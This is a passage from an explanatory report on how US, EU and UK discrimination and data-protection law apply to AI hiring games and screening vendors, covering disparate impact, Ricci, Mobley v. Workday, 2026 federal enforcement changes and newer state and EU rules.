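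The Office of Legal Counsel wants the second step to be much easier for employers. It argues that aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, that an employer needs only a rational business reason for using one, and that the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion validity study alone, including a full description of every performance measure and how the employer recorded it. It also complains, fairly, that a firm with 22 employees can't run a study that meets these standards, and that the cost may discourage employers from trying new methods.

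The legal argument is more doubtful. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it said it meant to codify the ideas of job-relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. *Albemarle* is one of those decisions. The Office relies mainly on a 2015 housing case, in which the Court said defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

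A presumption of job-relatedness also suits some tests better than others. A typing test is clearly related to a typist's job, but the dot game may be connected to selling insurance only through the insurer's list of good agents. A court that presumes the game is job-related would then be presuming that the list is sound.

### Why a model may never face this test

The employer has to prove job-relatedness only if the applicant first proves a disparity. Under the Guidelines, an employer doesn't have to validate a test that has no adverse impact, and if a test does have one, the employer may remove the impact instead of validating the test. Because pymetrics deployed only models that passed the four-fifths rule, its clients were also less likely to have to defend their choice of employees.

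Vendors' publicity in 2019 reflected these incentives. Of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues surveyed, 15 mentioned bias, adverse impact or compliance on their websites, but only five gave any information about validation. One of those five, pymetrics, gave one small case study.

Suppose the insurer's managers fill the in group with their friends, and the vendor finds a model with impact ratios above 0.8 for both sex and race. A rejected applicant may well have no disparate impact claim under Title VII, however badly the managers chose. Favouring friends is bad management, but the law doesn't forbid it unless it disadvantages a protected group.

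An employer that meets the four-fifths rule can still face a claim of adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Some courts require less. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court found that Black police officers had shown a disparity in a hair test for drugs, even though almost all officers of both races passed and the impact ratio was close to 1. A vendor with thousands of applicants could face a similar claim over a model with a ratio of 0.9.

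Good overall figures don't protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first step towards promotion, then chose among those who passed:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

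The state argued that nobody could complain about the exam when Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals. A Black candidate who failed the exam gained nothing from another Black candidate's promotion. An insurer therefore can't excuse a racial gap in its game results by hiring more Black applicants at the interview stage.

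*Teal* concerned the stages of one hiring process, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to results pooled across different jobs, like the pymetrics results that hid gaps in individual positions.

### Whether a vendor may change a model to narrow the gaps

If a model fails the four-fifths rule, some ways of fixing it are illegal. The 1991 amendments ban employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So the insurer can't add five points to every woman's score or give women a lower pass mark.

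pymetrics did neither. It searched for features that narrowed the gap between groups, then scored everyone by the same formula. Whether this counts as altering results on the basis of sex or race is unsettled, and the case both sides turn to is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

When New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams in its fire department, 58% of white candidates passed the lieutenants' exam, but only 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates did. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the exam results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination against the firefighters who had done well. To discard the results because of race, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the exams might have been job-related.

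Defenders of adjusted models point out that *Ricci* also allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers a fair opportunity to people of every race. The firefighters had studied for an exam whose rules they knew, but when a vendor picks a model before anyone applies, no applicant loses a score they had already earned. Defenders can also cite the third step of a disparate impact case, under which employers are liable if they refuse a less discriminatory alternative. Employers can hardly look for one without comparing results by group.

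Critics reply that the vendor's motive is the same whenever it acts. Suppose the vendor rejects the insurer's most accurate model because it passes too few women, and a man who would have passed under that model fails under the one chosen instead. He can argue that he lost his chance because of his sex. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this view of race, arguing that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

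The Office's position is hard to apply consistently. The Office accepts that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. To avoid that liability, the insurer would have to compare the models' effects on racial groups and choose the model with the smaller gap. By the Office's own reasoning, that choice could count as discrimination.

The risk probably depends on whether the vendor gives up accuracy and when it acts. Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models before anyone plays seems the easiest to defend. Giving up accuracy to satisfy the four-fifths rule is harder to defend, and rescoring people who have already applied comes closest to what New Haven did. When pymetrics withdrew a model that failed on real applicants, using the replacement only for later applicants would have been safer than rescoring the earlier ones.

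According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can also no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which the agency withdrew from 6 July 2026. The guidelines had encouraged employers to replace practices that had an adverse impact.

An employer can better defend changing its definition if it does so for business reasons. Suppose the insurer stops judging agents by new sales because customers keep cancelling, and the new in group happens to include more women. The insurer can explain the change without mentioning sex.

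### Federal enforcement in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, but the law itself hasn't changed. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability in all contexts and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC had removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website that January, and it later stopped investigating disparate impact charges.

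The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. She welcomed it, saying it clarified the constitutional limits of disparate impact, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. An employer that follows the opinion could still lose in court, because it is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC.

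National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation records and data on applicants' race and sex. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. It is unclear whether the EEOC had issued a final rule by early December.

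Other agencies can still apply the Guidelines, but the government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to them from its hiring rules. The EEOC also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

In July, the EEOC proposed to end the yearly reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their staff. It has used these reports to set enforcement priorities and support some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Without the reports, a future EEOC would find it harder to spot an insurer that hires few Black agents.

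Rejected applicants can still sue once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and the agency has closed it, and states enforce their own discrimination laws. According to the National Law Review article, rescinding the Guidelines would remove an accepted way of proving job-relatedness but not the need to prove it. Courts may keep applying the same principles, which rest partly on Supreme Court decisions. An insurer that threw away its records of how it chose the in group could have no defence.

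### Suing the vendor

Rejected applicants may prefer to sue the vendor because it holds the data and serves many employers. The test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Chang, Lin read Workday's software as taking part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

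The employer gives a vendor like pymetrics the names of good employees rather than criteria. The vendor's software determines that reaction time matters and by how much, and the vendor turns the result into a recommendation. The vendor could argue that it applies the employer's criteria because the employer chose those employees, but on Judge Lin's reasoning, this looks more like taking part in the decision than carrying out instructions.

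An agent normally acts under someone else's control, which is harder to show when the employer can't inspect the model. Chang argues that the employer needs only the right to control the vendor, and has that right if it can change settings, audit results, override recommendations or end the contract. Clients of pymetrics could also choose the in group and move the cut-offs, so they had more control than many employers that buy screening software.

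The EEOC supported the agent theory in a brief to the court (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Chang argues that the theory would still hold without the EEOC's support, because it is based on the statute's wording and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, for example if a tool trained itself on each employer's staff. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she rejected this as a reason to refuse a collective case, since the shared injury was having to compete on unequal terms under the scoring system. That reasoning could also help applicants sue a hiring-games vendor together, although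 they might later have to show what each model did.

Age claims are especially relevant to hiring games because the largest group difference in pymetrics' patent was by age, and the company didn't check its models for that difference before deployment. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't affect age discrimination law. But an employer can defend against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

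Workday also argues that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)).

A month earlier, she had let claims under California law go ahead even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court also accepted that an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

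Vendor liability would put pressure on the company best placed to compare models across employers. It could also make a vendor legally responsible for a definition its client wrote. A vendor that expects to defend a list of 75 names in court has good reason to ask the employer how it chose them and to keep a record of the answer.

### Newer rules on automated hiring

States, cities and the European Union have written rules specifically for automated decisions. Most of them check results or require notices, and few ask why the employer considers certain people good:

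| Rule | Start | Checks outcomes by group | Examines the definition of a good employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes | No |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Yes, if someone brings a claim | Only if the employer has to justify the test; requires records |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | January 2026 | Yes, if someone brings a claim | Not directly |
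| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Postponed to June 2026 for revision | Yes, as first passed | Partly, as first passed |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 for hiring systems | Yes, through checks for bias | Yes, mainly through the vendor's own documentation |

New York City requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts performance. Under certain conditions, employers may also rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, so the results can fail to show a gap at one employer.

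Employers in the city must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics a tool assesses. The insurer could probably comply by listing "attention" and "risk-taking" without mentioning that it trained the model on last year's top sellers.

California's regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems and expressly mention games. An employer can cite its bias testing in its defence, and a court can consider how good the testing was. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer, which should cover the in group's gameplay and labels. The state doesn't review the list in advance, but an applicant's lawyer could ask to see it.

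Starting in January 2027, separate California privacy rules will generally let people opt out of automated hiring decisions. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess how well applicants would do the work, and if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An insurer that relied on this exception would need some evidence that its model works.

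Illinois forbids employers to use AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and bans using postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. It also requires employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants. If an employer defined a good employee by length of service, and that definition favoured people who live nearby, the ban on postcodes wouldn't cover it, though the ban on discriminatory effects might.

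Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by requiring vendors to describe their training data and employers to assess each system's purpose, performance and risks every year. It would also have entitled rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal to a person. Legislators postponed the act to rewrite it, and the final duties may be narrower.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the definition itself. It treats systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their vendors must examine the training data for bias and document how they collected and labelled it. They must also state what they assume the data measure and what the system is designed to optimise. The vendor of the insurer's model would have to explain why selling more than the median last year is a suitable sign of a good agent.

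The explanation may not get much scrutiny, because vendors of hiring systems generally check their own compliance, with no outside body approving the system first. Most of these duties also fall on the vendor, but the employer chose the agents, so the vendor would have to get the reasons from the employer. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027.

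Under existing discrimination law in the EU and the UK, an employer whose practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Once someone has shown that disadvantage, as they must in the United States too, a tribunal could ask whether the insurer needs to define good agents by sales alone. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination laws don't cover groups that an AI system creates, unless they overlap with protected ones. People who play the dot game slowly could be such a group.

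Data protection law gives individuals some rights without requiring them to prove a disparity. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can generally object to a significant decision made entirely by a computer. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a fit score.

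The UK loosened its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Employers there can make more decisions by computer alone, provided they tell people, let them challenge the decision and offer human review. Review is of limited use if the reviewer just follows the recommendation, which Zuiderveen Borgesius warns people tend to do when they lack the time, context or skill to judge for themselves. A recruiter who sees only "Not Recommended" can't tell whether the insurer chose its good agents sensibly.
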